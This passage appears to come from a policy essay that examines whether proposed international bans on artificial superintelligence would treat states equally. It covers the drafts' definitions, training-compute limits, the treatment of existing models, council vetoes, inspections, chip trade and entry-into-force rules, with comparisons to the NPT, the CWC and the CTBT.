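Survey experiments can test the effect of fairness more directly, because researchers can change one feature of an agreement and leave the rest alone. *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion* reports two such experiments on Americans' support for trade agreements. Republicans strongly favoured agreements that gave the United States a veto, while Democrats preferred equal votes. People's views of how fair the rules were partly explained these preferences, as did how much they expected the country to benefit and how far they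 trusted the negotiators.

This suggests that the appeal of equal rules varies even within one country. Many voters in a powerful state prefer rules that favour them. A government that needs their support may find it harder to win approval at home for an equal treaty than for a tiered one, even if other countries accept the equal treaty more readily. But the experiments concerned trade, and people might judge a veto differently in a weapons treaty.

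In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) surveyed 1,219 Americans about the TPNW, which places the same obligations on every state. They showed some of them the US government's criticisms of the treaty, or cues about what other groups thought. The government's criticisms increased opposition most, especially the arguments that the treaty would harm security or existing institutions. None of the messages much changed people's underlying dislike of nuclear weapons. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main result from the original data and found no coding errors. In their further analysis, women responded more to the security arguments and men to the institutional ones.

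The TPNW's equal obligations did not protect it from the argument that it would make Americans less safe. But the experiment did not compare it with a treaty with tiered obligations, so it cannot show whether equality won the TPNW any support. Also, governments rather than voters ratify treaties, and the governments of states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection have mostly opposed the TPNW on security grounds too.

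Interviews with diplomats and officials give evidence from people closer to the decisions. For *Nuclear Injustice in New York*, Kulacki (2026) went three times to the NPT review conference that began in April 2026 to ask participants about the treaty's injustice. Kulacki works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for disarmament, and the essay is not a systematic survey, but it shows that the grievance persists among people who still attend the treaty's meetings. In Johnson's interviews on the CTBT, by contrast, officials and experts talked mostly about which rival should ratify first.

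## Writing an AI prohibition: what is banned and what the leading states keep

Most proposals for a worldwide ban on advanced AI concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers doubt that anyone could control it. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, published a statement against building it (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement, reproduced in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the work. The signatories include the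 AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total number of signatories at more than 50,000.

The one-sentence statement leaves nearly everything to the drafter, including whose scientists must agree and which country's public must approve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This distinction matters for equality because states that expect a prohibition to end will want to know how they will compare with other states when it does.

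A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards ASI as a threat to human survival. Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy ASI "by any means", or to try to, and requires it to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce ASI, each party also gives up activities that "materially advance" towards it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

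The House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026 (Clement-Jones, 2026, *Superintelligent AI*). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban ASI in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security.

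In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on ASI and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent ASI anywhere in the world. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the present Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Neither government supports a prohibition.

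### Defining something nobody has built

The proposals do not agree on what they would ban.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| The 2025 statement | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Scher and colleagues, introduction | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
| Scher and colleagues, Article II | AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
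| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; also AI that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment |
| ControlAI's draft of the British bill | AI that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |

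The American definition has the lowest threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force, since the leading models already match most people at many kinds of written work, including programming and mathematics. If such models count as ASI, the United States and China already have it, and a treaty with this definition would have possessor states from the start. The bill provides for this by having its new department supervise the destruction of any ASI.

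Article II of the Scher draft sets a much higher bar, which presumably no existing system reaches. But no inspector could safely test whether a system can destroy humanity, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. The CWC's quantity test for toxic chemicals works similarly.

A treaty needs one standard for all its members, which the British definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not provide. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, measures an AI system against the authorities of one country. If each member applied that test to its own authorities, the same system might count as ASI in Fiji, whose police and army it could defeat, but remain lawful in the United States.

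### The case that the ban would be equal

No state has ASI on any of the stricter definitions, which is the best argument that a ban would treat states equally. Every party would give up something it does not have, so an ASI treaty, unlike the NPT, would have no existing possessors to exempt.

The leading states would also give up the most. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would prevent some useful AI from being built, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They think ASI built anywhere would endanger everybody, so a country with no AI companies would get the same protection while losing far less. Similarly, the CWC's heaviest duties fell on the states with the largest arsenals.

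A 1995 protocol set a small precedent for banning a weapon before armies adopt it. It prohibits states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. It is narrower than the proposed ASI ban because it does not stop states from developing such lasers.

That protocol belongs to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The main approach in the talks would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, with the same rules for every state. The expert group in Geneva works by consensus and has produced no treaty. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution asking the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five that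 voted against it. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Several armies already use weapons with some autonomy, so they might have to give up weapons in service under such a treaty, whereas an ASI ban would not require any state to do so.

The argument for equality is sound for ASI itself. But Article I also covers the steps towards ASI, and some states are far ahead on those.

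### The limits on training

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training sets these numbers and takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues limit this training compute. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The last column of the table shows how long the training would take on 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

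| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Up to a week |
| New models, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers must report the run in advance, get inspectors' approval and use only approved techniques | One week to two years |
| New models, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Existing models, further training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

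Further training of existing models must also be reported and approved if it uses 10^22 FLOP or more. The agreement's technical body may make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. It may also change the limits, but the governing council can veto those changes.

The 10^24 limit was slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods can produce more capable models with the same compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also points out that a compute limit alone does not stop progress, since developers can still improve their algorithms and data. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI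 much more capable or much cheaper to train.

All these rules have the same wording for every party, so the draft passes on the first of the seven questions, which is whether the treaty bans the same conduct for everyone.

### What the leading states would keep

The draft bans training large models but not having them, so the owner of a model that exceeded the limit before the agreement took effect can go on running it. Scher and colleagues estimated that there were 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025.

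| Asset | What the owner may do | What a newcomer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Released models above the limit | Keep and run them | Copies, if the owner has published the weights; otherwise only the access the owner sells |
| Unreleased models above the limit | Keep and run them | Nothing, unless the owner agrees |
| AI chips | Keep them, with monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s | New chips, normally with approval |
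| Chip factories | Keep them, under monitoring | Equipment only after a case-by-case decision |
| Training data | Keep it | Whatever it can collect or buy |
| Skilled staff | Employ them, but not for prohibited research | Recruits for permitted work |

The unreleased models matter most for equality. AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and under Article XIII of the draft, no party gets access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. A government could use such a model for intelligence work or weapons design, while other governments could neither buy it nor lawfully train one like it.

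Skills are also hard to share. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and note a common belief that a few hundred of them are critical. These people could no longer do prohibited research, but they would remember how they trained the largest models. Because the draft also forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research, much of that knowledge would stay in the countries that had it at the start.

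The agreement would therefore stop the United States from getting further ahead, but it would not fully end the American lead. According to Finke, American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and the draft would let the United States keep those models. Both countries would keep a much larger lead over almost everyone else.

### A newcomer under the limit

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from the same year, took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would let both remain in use. A Brazilian company that then wanted to train a model of the same quality with the same methods could use only 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek used and a fifth of what OpenAI used, so it could not match either model.

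Better methods would normally solve its problem. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Matching DeepSeek-R1 would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10^23 after two, so the Brazilian company could do it lawfully after about fifteen months. But by then a training run at the limit would also produce a more dangerous model than the limit was supposed to allow. To hold capability steady, the limit has to fall threefold a year as well:

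10^24 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^23

| Years from the start | Limit that holds capability steady | Compute needed to match DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.9 × 10^22 |

The company always needs four times as much compute as it may use. If the ban on research worked perfectly, methods would stop improving and the limit could stay at 10^24, so the gap would not change. The company catches up only if methods improve while the limit stays the same, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

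The threefold fall is an average, and progress can be more sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Even at the average rate, the limit would drop within about four years to an amount that 16 H100s can handle in nine days. The draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, so the treaty would have to track much smaller groups of chips than the draft covers.

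These two models are the mildest cases of inequality because their makers published the weights. The Brazilian company can download and run DeepSeek-R1, and can train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, on the same terms as DeepSeek. The advantage is greater for closed models, which their owners run on their own servers. If a company had used 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, to train a closed model before the agreement, nobody else could copy that model.

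Finke describes a latecomer that obtains enough chips to train at the limit and so roughly catches up with the leaders. That can happen if the limit is close to the scale of the leaders' own training, as Finke assumes, but not if it is well below that. A limit high enough for newcomers to match the best existing model would be fairer, but it would also let dozens of countries build models that the agreement's supporters already consider close to dangerous.

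The second of the seven questions is whether every party must give up what others may not acquire. The AI draft passes this test for ASI but fails it for the large models that already exist, because states that have these models may keep them while others may not make their own. The failure is clearer than in the CTBT, which lets experienced states keep their test data.

A rule of this kind would also give companies a reason to start their largest training runs as soon as negotiations look serious, because any model finished before the agreement takes effect would be lawful. France held a last series of nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996 for much the same reason. Drafters could discourage such a rush by exempting only models that existed on a fixed date before the talks began. They would then have to decide what happens to models finished between that date and the treaty taking effect.

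ControlAI's draft bill has a similar problem. It treats work meant to produce a "material improvement" in certain dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, as work towards ASI. A company whose model can already hack at an expert level can keep it, provided that the model falls short of ASI, but a rival that trains a weaker model to the same level commits an offence.

### Deleting the large models

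An AI treaty that followed the CWC would require the deletion of every model above the limit. Of the three designs here, only this one aims at equal outcomes as well as equal wording, because everyone would start again from models trained with at most 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite two treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not go that far, because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

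Deleting models may also become necessary for safety. Once a model can speed up the creation of ASI just by running, a ban on training is not enough, and a treaty must also control how people use the model or require its deletion. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do this, but models have improved a good deal since then.

It is hard to verify that an AI model has been destroyed. When the United States destroyed its nerve gas, inspectors could weigh what went into the plant, and no gas was left afterwards. An inspector who watches a company erase a model cannot tell whether a copy exists elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single portable disk. Verifying that every copy is gone is hopeless for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, since people all over the world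 have downloaded them. Scher and colleagues concede that it is not feasible to stop the use of models with published weights.

Inspectors could at least check that nobody was running a banned model in big data centres, which have the thousands of chips needed to serve a large model to millions of users. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold that trillion-weight model, and the draft does not require monitoring of so small a cluster. A government could use one to run a hidden copy for a few analysts or weapons designers.

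A hidden copy of a model would also give its owner a greater advantage if every other state had deleted its models. If one state cheated, those that obeyed would be worse off than if all had kept their models, and a state that had owned the strongest models would be best placed to cheat.

ControlAI's bill orders the destruction of a model, including every copy and backup, but only after a British court has convicted someone. A court can send the police to search and can imprison people who hide files, but no treaty body has such powers over a government. Under a treaty, deletion is probably realistic only for a few unreleased models that have never left well-guarded data centres, and even then other states would rely partly on whistleblowers and spies.

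### Freezing things as they are

The Scher draft instead follows the test ban in prohibiting the dangerous activity while letting every state keep what it already has. This requires the least of the United States and China, and the agreement would achieve very little without them. It is also easier to verify. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and with current methods it needs much faster connections between them than running a finished model. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections in a data centre so that its chips can run old models but not train new ones.

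Other states can oppose a freeze by repeating India's argument about nuclear tests almost word for word. They can say that the leading states would stop once they had what they needed, and that the rule would then keep everyone else below them. The longer governments wait to agree, the stronger the models that the leading states would keep under a freeze.

How long the freeze lasts therefore matters a lot. For AI, the equivalent of India's disarmament timetable would be a date or a test for lifting the limits, so that others could catch up. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until researchers have solved the problem of controlling ASI, and think this could take decades. Finke surveyed earlier arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.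 Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development.

Finke expects the limit to rise in steps, which would help newcomers. Once it reached 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Brazilian company could lawfully match both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and their exemption would no longer matter. An advantage in nuclear test data does not shrink in this way, because a test ban does not raise its limit over time. But a newcomer would still need chips, data and trained people. If the limit rose quickly, the states with the largest data centres would be the first to use the new allowance.

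### Keeping the models but sharing access

Under the third design, owners keep their large models but must let every party use them. The draft's preamble refers to preserving access to AI's benefits, and an early stage of the plan includes a suggestion to pool resources so that not every country needs a complete AI programme. Neither gives a country the right to use a particular model, and Article XIII protects the owner.

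Sharing could mean handing over the weights or selling access to the model on the owner's servers. Handing over the weights would be more equal, since nobody could take them back. It would also be reckless with the most capable models, because any new holder could leak the weights or remove the safeguards, and the owner could not then cut that holder off. Access through servers is safer, because the owner can watch for misuse and cut off a user who is planning an attack, but it leaves the user dependent on the owner's goodwill. A ministry in Nairobi that ran its tax system on an American model could lose access to the model in a trade dispute.

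Article XI of the CWC is a discouraging precedent, since the main exporters kept their export controls despite its promise of free trade. An AI treaty would need something firmer, such as published terms that are the same for all parties, and servers that the treaty's own organisation controls in several countries. Enforcing access would at least be easier than enforcing deletion, because a country that loses access knows immediately and can complain.

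Owners would still have some advantages. They would see what other governments asked their models, unless the treaty's organisation ran the servers. Armed forces would also be very unlikely to share models they had adapted for their own use.

A freeze is the most likely of the three designs to get signed, while deletion is the most equal on paper but the least verifiable. The best compromise is probably a freeze that lets an owner keep a model above the limit only if it offers access to every party on the same terms, and requires it to delete any model it is unwilling to share. Companies already sell access to most of their released models, so the condition would change little for those. Owners would find it much harder to accept for the strongest unreleased models, which some would call too dangerous to share. An owner that really believes this has a good reason to delete the model, but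 other states could not be sure that it had.

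## Running an AI prohibition: who decides, who is inspected and who must join

Under any of these designs, somebody has to approve exceptions, adjust the limits and decide when to inspect a suspicious building. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, this is the job of an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget and appoints the head of the technical body that does the daily work. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the draft, also published a shorter account, *Summary* (2026), which describes the council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of these two countries.

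Parties outside the council have little say. The council may invite some of them to its discussions, where they can speak but not vote. Each party sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, but a council member can veto those decisions too. The council must invite all parties to a review conference every three years.

| Matter | Chemical Weapons Convention | AI draft |
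|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 members, elected for two years | The United States and China, plus any states they agree to add |
| Vetoes in the council | None | One for each member |
| Challenge inspections | Go ahead unless 31 members vote to stop them | Go ahead only if every council member agrees |
| Accused state's vote | Suspended for that decision | Not suspended |
| Amendments to the articles | Any party can block them | The council alone adopts them, for all parties |
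| Regular budget | All members pay | Only council members pay |

The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of sites on their own territory. Each would presumably also have to consent to a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. They would still watch each other through their intelligence services, as the draft expects, but most other countries have no comparable way to check on either.

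The AI draft's rule on amendments is harsher than the NPT's. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a change to the NPT, but they cannot impose one, because an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Under the AI draft, two governments could rewrite the obligations of every other party. A party that objected could only leave or recommend a different amendment, which the council need not adopt.

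### The case for a small council

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for this arrangement. First, no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, so the council should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". Second, AI changes quickly, and a small council can adapt the agreement more easily. They leave the final membership to negotiation and expect that states with particular leverage over AI may get seats.

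Speed is a weak argument for a smaller council. Under the CWC, a slow council cannot delay a challenge inspection, because the inspection goes ahead by default. Nobody has tested this rule, but it does not depend on the council's size. In an emergency, the AI draft also lets the head of the technical body change the training limits at once, for thirty days, without asking the council. Two rivals with vetoes may well take longer to agree than 41 states without them.

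The argument from power is better. The United States and China both accepted a council without vetoes in the CWC, but AI matters far more to them than chemical weapons did. In 1996 China refused to sign the test ban until its negotiators raised the number of votes needed for an inspection. It is unlikely to let a majority of other governments decide who enters its data centres. Some form of veto may therefore be needed to get both countries to join. But that is no reason to deny every other country a vote, since a council of twenty could also have two members with vetoes.

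MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) offers a different justification. It compares the agreement to a wartime alliance, such as the one in which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their hostility to fight Nazi Germany. It also distinguishes the agreement from non-proliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. The agreement would stop everyone, including superpowers, from developing ASI.

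That is a fair answer to the objection that the ban itself copies the NPT, but it does not settle who should run the ban. The wartime example is less reassuring on this point than it looks. MIRI notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, but the main victors of the Second World War also gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes in the UN Security Council, which they still have eighty years later.

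### The 16-chip rule

Monitoring under the AI draft depends on finding and watching the chips. Each party must place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that it has declared to the technical body. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that the draft uses as its standard, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At full speed, they would reach the level at which training is banned in about two years:

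10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 731 days

Reaching 10^22 FLOP, where training needs approval, takes a hundredth of that time, or about a week. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the ban threshold in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore do the small training runs that the draft allows without approval, and could break the approval rules fairly easily, but would need far longer to train a banned model.

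Parties would have 120 days to find and declare their larger clusters, and would then update their registers every 90 days. They would have to announce each transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. At the declared sites, the technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic. If the body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

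The threshold of 16 H100s is low, because according to MIRI a well-funded university laboratory has about that many. Scher and colleagues would let data centres with more than 10,000 chips stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities. Their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely. The move would therefore burden smaller owners such as universities rather than large technology companies. The inconvenience is modest, since many laboratories already rent computing power remotely.

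### Who would be inspected, and by whom

Most of the monitoring would take place in the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* later put China's share at about 11 percent, based on the electrical power of the chips each country owns. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though many of these would not have enough AI chips to fall under the rule.

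The burden would also fall on very few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A country with no cluster above the threshold would have nothing to declare under the draft. CWC inspectors similarly go mostly to states with large chemical industries.

The council can order at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless it agrees to change the number. Because the limit is the same for every country, it restricts inspectors more in large ones. Twenty inspections would be plenty for Fiji but too few to cover much of the United States.

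The draft also allows lighter checks at sites that matter to national security, relying more on automatic equipment and giving foreign inspectors less access. Any party may have such sites, but states with the largest armed forces and intelligence services have the most to protect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might suffer if other countries saw this as unfair. The CWC's managed access is a better model, because every host follows the same rules when negotiating what inspectors may see.

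A more serious inequality is in who does the inspecting. OPCW inspectors work for the organisation, whatever their nationality. Under the AI draft, a company in any member country needs written approval to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP. The approval must come from inspectors who represent the United States and China and are physically present, and either side can refuse. The same two governments would interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

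The United States and China would also learn more than anyone else. Before a training run of this size, the developer must submit its code and give the technical body access to its data. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. The draft includes safeguards against copying and leaks, but a Brazilian company, for example, would still be showing its methods to officials of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. Letting the technical body's own staff approve training and keep the code to themselves would remove this problem without weakening the limits.

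Better technology could reduce the need for foreign inspectors, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that proposals for AI treaties rely on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and colleagues think reasonably secure versions might take two to five years to develop, and until then they would use people on site.

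Such tools could also deepen the inequality. One method the draft lists, remote deactivation, would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Two governments acting together could then switch off a third country's data centres, but not each other's, because the council acts by consensus.

### Chips for members only

Under Article I of the AI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. Article VI sets the terms of trade:

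| Goods | Sales between parties | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Need the consent of every council member | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | Free | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

The last row covers chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues say that members could end this too. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that companies there do not profit from looser rules. It expects the chips that non-members already own to wear out and become obsolete.

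The CWC also penalises non-members, but much less. Its trade limits cover only the listed chemicals, so non-members can trade freely in nearly everything else and build their own chemical industries. A country that stayed outside the AI agreement would lose access to a technology its whole economy uses, and would struggle to make its own because so few companies know how.

MIRI also proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters. Poorer countries would get technical help and cost-sharing, because the monitoring would otherwise be expensive for their size. These benefits would be good reasons to join, but the articles of the draft do not guarantee them.

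A state's signature is weaker evidence that it willingly accepted a treaty's terms if the penalties for refusing to sign were harsh. If states had to join or go without chips, the fact that every party agreed to a two-member council would do less to justify it.

Trade between members would not be fully equal either. The council would judge each sale of chip-making equipment by the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the agreement. This is sensible because a factory can produce chips for many years after its owner withdraws, but it means the two states with the most AI would decide which other countries could build up a chip industry. The council could also cap world production of AI chips, and the draft does not say how the council would divide the allowance.

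Governments already use chips in this way without a treaty. American export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them cover dozens of countries, as Scher and colleagues note. The United States has also been trying to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China might gain from the draft, because it would share control over trade that the United States now restricts on its own. A country aligned with neither would have to satisfy both governments.

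### Protective Actions

Article XII of the AI draft goes well beyond sanctions. If a party has credible evidence that any state or other actor is working towards ASI in breach of the agreement's limits, or is about to, it may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres, even if the target has not joined the agreement.

Except in an emergency, a party must try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it attacks. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and its purpose may not be to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The council reviews each case afterwards.

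Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force with or without an agreement if they thought ASI was about to kill everyone, so it is better to agree on limits and make the threat clear enough to deter violations. They cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Written limits are probably better than none, but in all of these cases stronger states attacked a weaker one.

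Two other provisions make Article XII more unequal than it looks. The draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build ASI, so a non-member might become a target for training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1's Chinese owner could lawfully keep that model. Parties also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, so a member whose data centre was bombed in one would already have agreed not to retaliate. If the United States or China had done the bombing, it could presumably veto a finding that the attack was unjustified.

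A non-member would have made no such promise, and a treaty it has not joined cannot take away its rights. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's approval. Few governments would accept that training an AI model is an armed attack. The CWC's strongest measures are sanctions and referral to the UN, and it gives its members no right to use force.

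Drafters could leave Article XII out and send serious cases to the Security Council, but five states have vetoes there. They could also keep the article and bar the attacker and its target from voting on the review. If the council had only two members and one of them was the attacker or the target, the other would judge alone, so this remedy needs a larger council.

### Which ratifications to require

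The draft AI agreement sets deadlines that run from its entry into force but does not say what conditions must be met for it to enter into force. MIRI describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later, so in effect only those two countries would have to ratify it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which sets human-rights principles, can take effect much more easily. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council member states, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But a ban on ASI that took effect with any five members, or any 65, might bind only countries that could not build ASI anyway. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty has this problem.

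A list of the states that matter most would be short. The last three places in the table below are on it because their companies help make AI chips.

| Place | Why the agreement would need it |
|---|---|
| United States | Most of the computing power; the leading chip designer, Nvidia |
| China | The second-largest share; its own emerging chip industry |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which makes almost all leading AI chips |
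| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of the fast memory AI chips need |

If each of the five were 95 percent likely to join, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five would be about 77 percent, compared with 10 percent for a list of 44. Each would still have a veto, though. The 95 percent is also only a guess, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is close to that likely to join today.

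Taiwan is hard to fit into a treaty because it is not a member of the UN and China regards it as part of its own territory. China would refuse to join a treaty that listed Taiwan among the states that must ratify it, but ignoring Taiwan would leave the most important chip factories in the world unsupervised. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI similar to the one Taiwan has under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by it, and accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

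This could work, but the draft would need changes. As written, Article VI would treat Taiwan as an outsider and normally refuse it chips and machinery. The rule on training inspectors would put Chinese officials in Taiwanese data centres, which Taiwan's government would surely reject. Staff of the technical body from other countries could do the job instead. Even so, Taiwan would have all of a member's duties but no vote.

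The treaty could also take effect only once its members have a set share of the world's AI computing power. The Paris climate agreement had a similar rule, taking effect once at least 55 parties with 55 percent of greenhouse gas emissions had joined. On the 2025 figures, the United States has about 75 percent of AI computing power, so any threshold above about 25 percent would give it a veto. China has about 15 percent, so a threshold above about 85 percent would give it one too. Either country could lose its veto as others built data centres, whereas a country named on a list of required members would keep it. But somebody would have to measure the shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where the chips are, and governments would argue about these estimates if a veto depended on them.

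Having the treaty take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, while letting each state set its own conditions for being bound, again looks like the better choice. The United States could ratify on condition that it is bound only once China ratifies, and China could do the reverse. Both would then become bound on the day the second of them ratified. The Netherlands could make its obligations depend on both having ratified, and no state could stop other members from setting up the inspectorate in the meantime.

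Without such a condition, the Netherlands would have good reason to wait. If it joined before the United States did, Article VI would normally forbid it to let ASML sell its machines to American chip factories. That might put useful pressure on Washington, but ASML would lose customers and the Dutch government would face the American response.

### Lifting the limits and leaving

The AI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues mention several possible conditions for lifting its limits, such as a consensus that methods for controlling ASI work. The council would decide whether to lift them, so either the United States or China could by itself keep the limits in place indefinitely.

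Finke gives the decision to more states. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training compute. The signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit, and would have five years to agree on them. The conditions would have to cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke prefers this to letting the organisation decide alone, because some governments will worry more about AI than others, and governments might find the organisation's conditions too lax or too strict.

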